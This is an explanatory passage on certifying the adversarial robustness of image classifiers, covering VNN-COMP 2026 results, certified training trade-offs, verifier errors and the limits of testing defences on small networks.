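Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give recent certified accuracies for seven-layer networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. The upper bound on robust accuracy counts both the certified images and those that timed out, because a complete verifier has found an error on all the others.

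| Network and budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |

The figure of 35.49% is probably not the record at 8/255. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), Lipschitz-based methods are the state of the art at this budget. These methods limit how fast a network's output can change. For example, if no logit can change by more than the size of the ℓ∞ perturbation, any image on which the correct class leads by more than 2ε is certified.

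The best measured accuracy is much higher, at 74.1% for Bartoldson and colleagues' model in Wang's shortened test, or about 73.6% after Wang's half-point correction. The 35% and 74% figures belong to different networks, so they aren't lower and upper bounds on the true robust accuracy of a good CIFAR-10 model. The seven-layer network's robust accuracy is at most 36.83%. Bartoldson's model is far larger, and exact methods can't verify it at this budget, so nothing proves that it is even 35% robust.

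The two networks were also trained differently. Certified training computes its loss from bounds such as interval bounds, so the network learns weights that keep those bounds tight. This usually lowers clean accuracy. The seven-layer network classifies 57.19% of unmodified images correctly, fewer than Bartoldson's model does under attack, so even a perfect verifier could not have closed the gap between the two results.

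The training of the seven-layer networks mixes two losses,

$$\alpha L_{\mathrm{ver}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\mathrm{adv}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{ver}}$ comes from interval bounds and is at least as large as the true worst-case loss, and $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ comes from an attack and is at most as large. Changing α trades clean accuracy against certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that reporting a single setting can therefore mislead. When they tuned each method for many trade-offs, recent progress looked smaller than the original papers had suggested, especially at larger budgets.

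Ranking networks by certified accuracy alone can give the wrong order, just as ranking them by attacks alone can. At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points higher than the wide network's. But the wide network has more than twice as many unresolved images, and the two networks' intervals overlap, so the wide one could be more robust.

### The 2026 verification competition

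The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers on shared problems and hardware. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 edition ranked 13 tools. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, came first and solved 3,164 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers describe as "vibe-coded", solved 3,108.

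The organisers and contributors choose problems of suitable difficulty, so these counts aren't certified accuracies. For a set of small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, for example, with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, they removed most images that PGD could break and those that a fast method could easily certify.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such failures; NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94; and α,β-CROWN had one. The right answer to most problems is unknown, so a false proof can be detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One set of problems therefore contains planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding.

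Rounding also causes disputes, because many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic while the deployed network uses rounded numbers. An image very close to the decision boundary can therefore get a different label from the one proved. Ladner and colleagues accept a counterexample as fully correct only if the input meets its limits exactly and a fixed reference program reproduces the violation. An evaluator can also run attacks on certified images to look for errors in the proofs.

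### From small networks to large ones

A proof applies only to the network it was made for. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably also fail on a small one, so testing a small, verifiable version can reveal a defence that doesn't work. Success on the small version is weaker evidence that the defence will work on a larger one. Their experiment made it more credible that adversarial training moves adversarial examples further from the original inputs, but the factor of 4.2 can't be applied to a modern CIFAR-10 network.

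An attack's error on small networks can't be used to correct its results on larger ones. In Tjeng and colleagues' experiments, the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed ranged from 11% to 43% on networks with the same architecture, so network size alone doesn't predict this share. The networks that are easiest to verify are also unusual because most of their neurons can't switch between active and inactive within the perturbation budget, which makes the logits nearly linear functions of the image in that range. That ought to help gradient attacks, so PGD might do worse on a large network whose neurons switch more often.

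Small networks are more useful for testing the attacks themselves. An evaluator can train a small version of a new defence, including its unusual component, and compare the planned attacks' results with a verifier's exact answers. If the attacks miss many adversarial examples there, they need improvement before anyone trusts them on the full model. This works only if the verifier can represent the component, which rules out a purification defence with dozens of denoising steps.

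A benchmark network's high parameter count doesn't show that verifiers can handle large networks at the usual budgets. The 2026 competition included VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but the problems for that network ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values.
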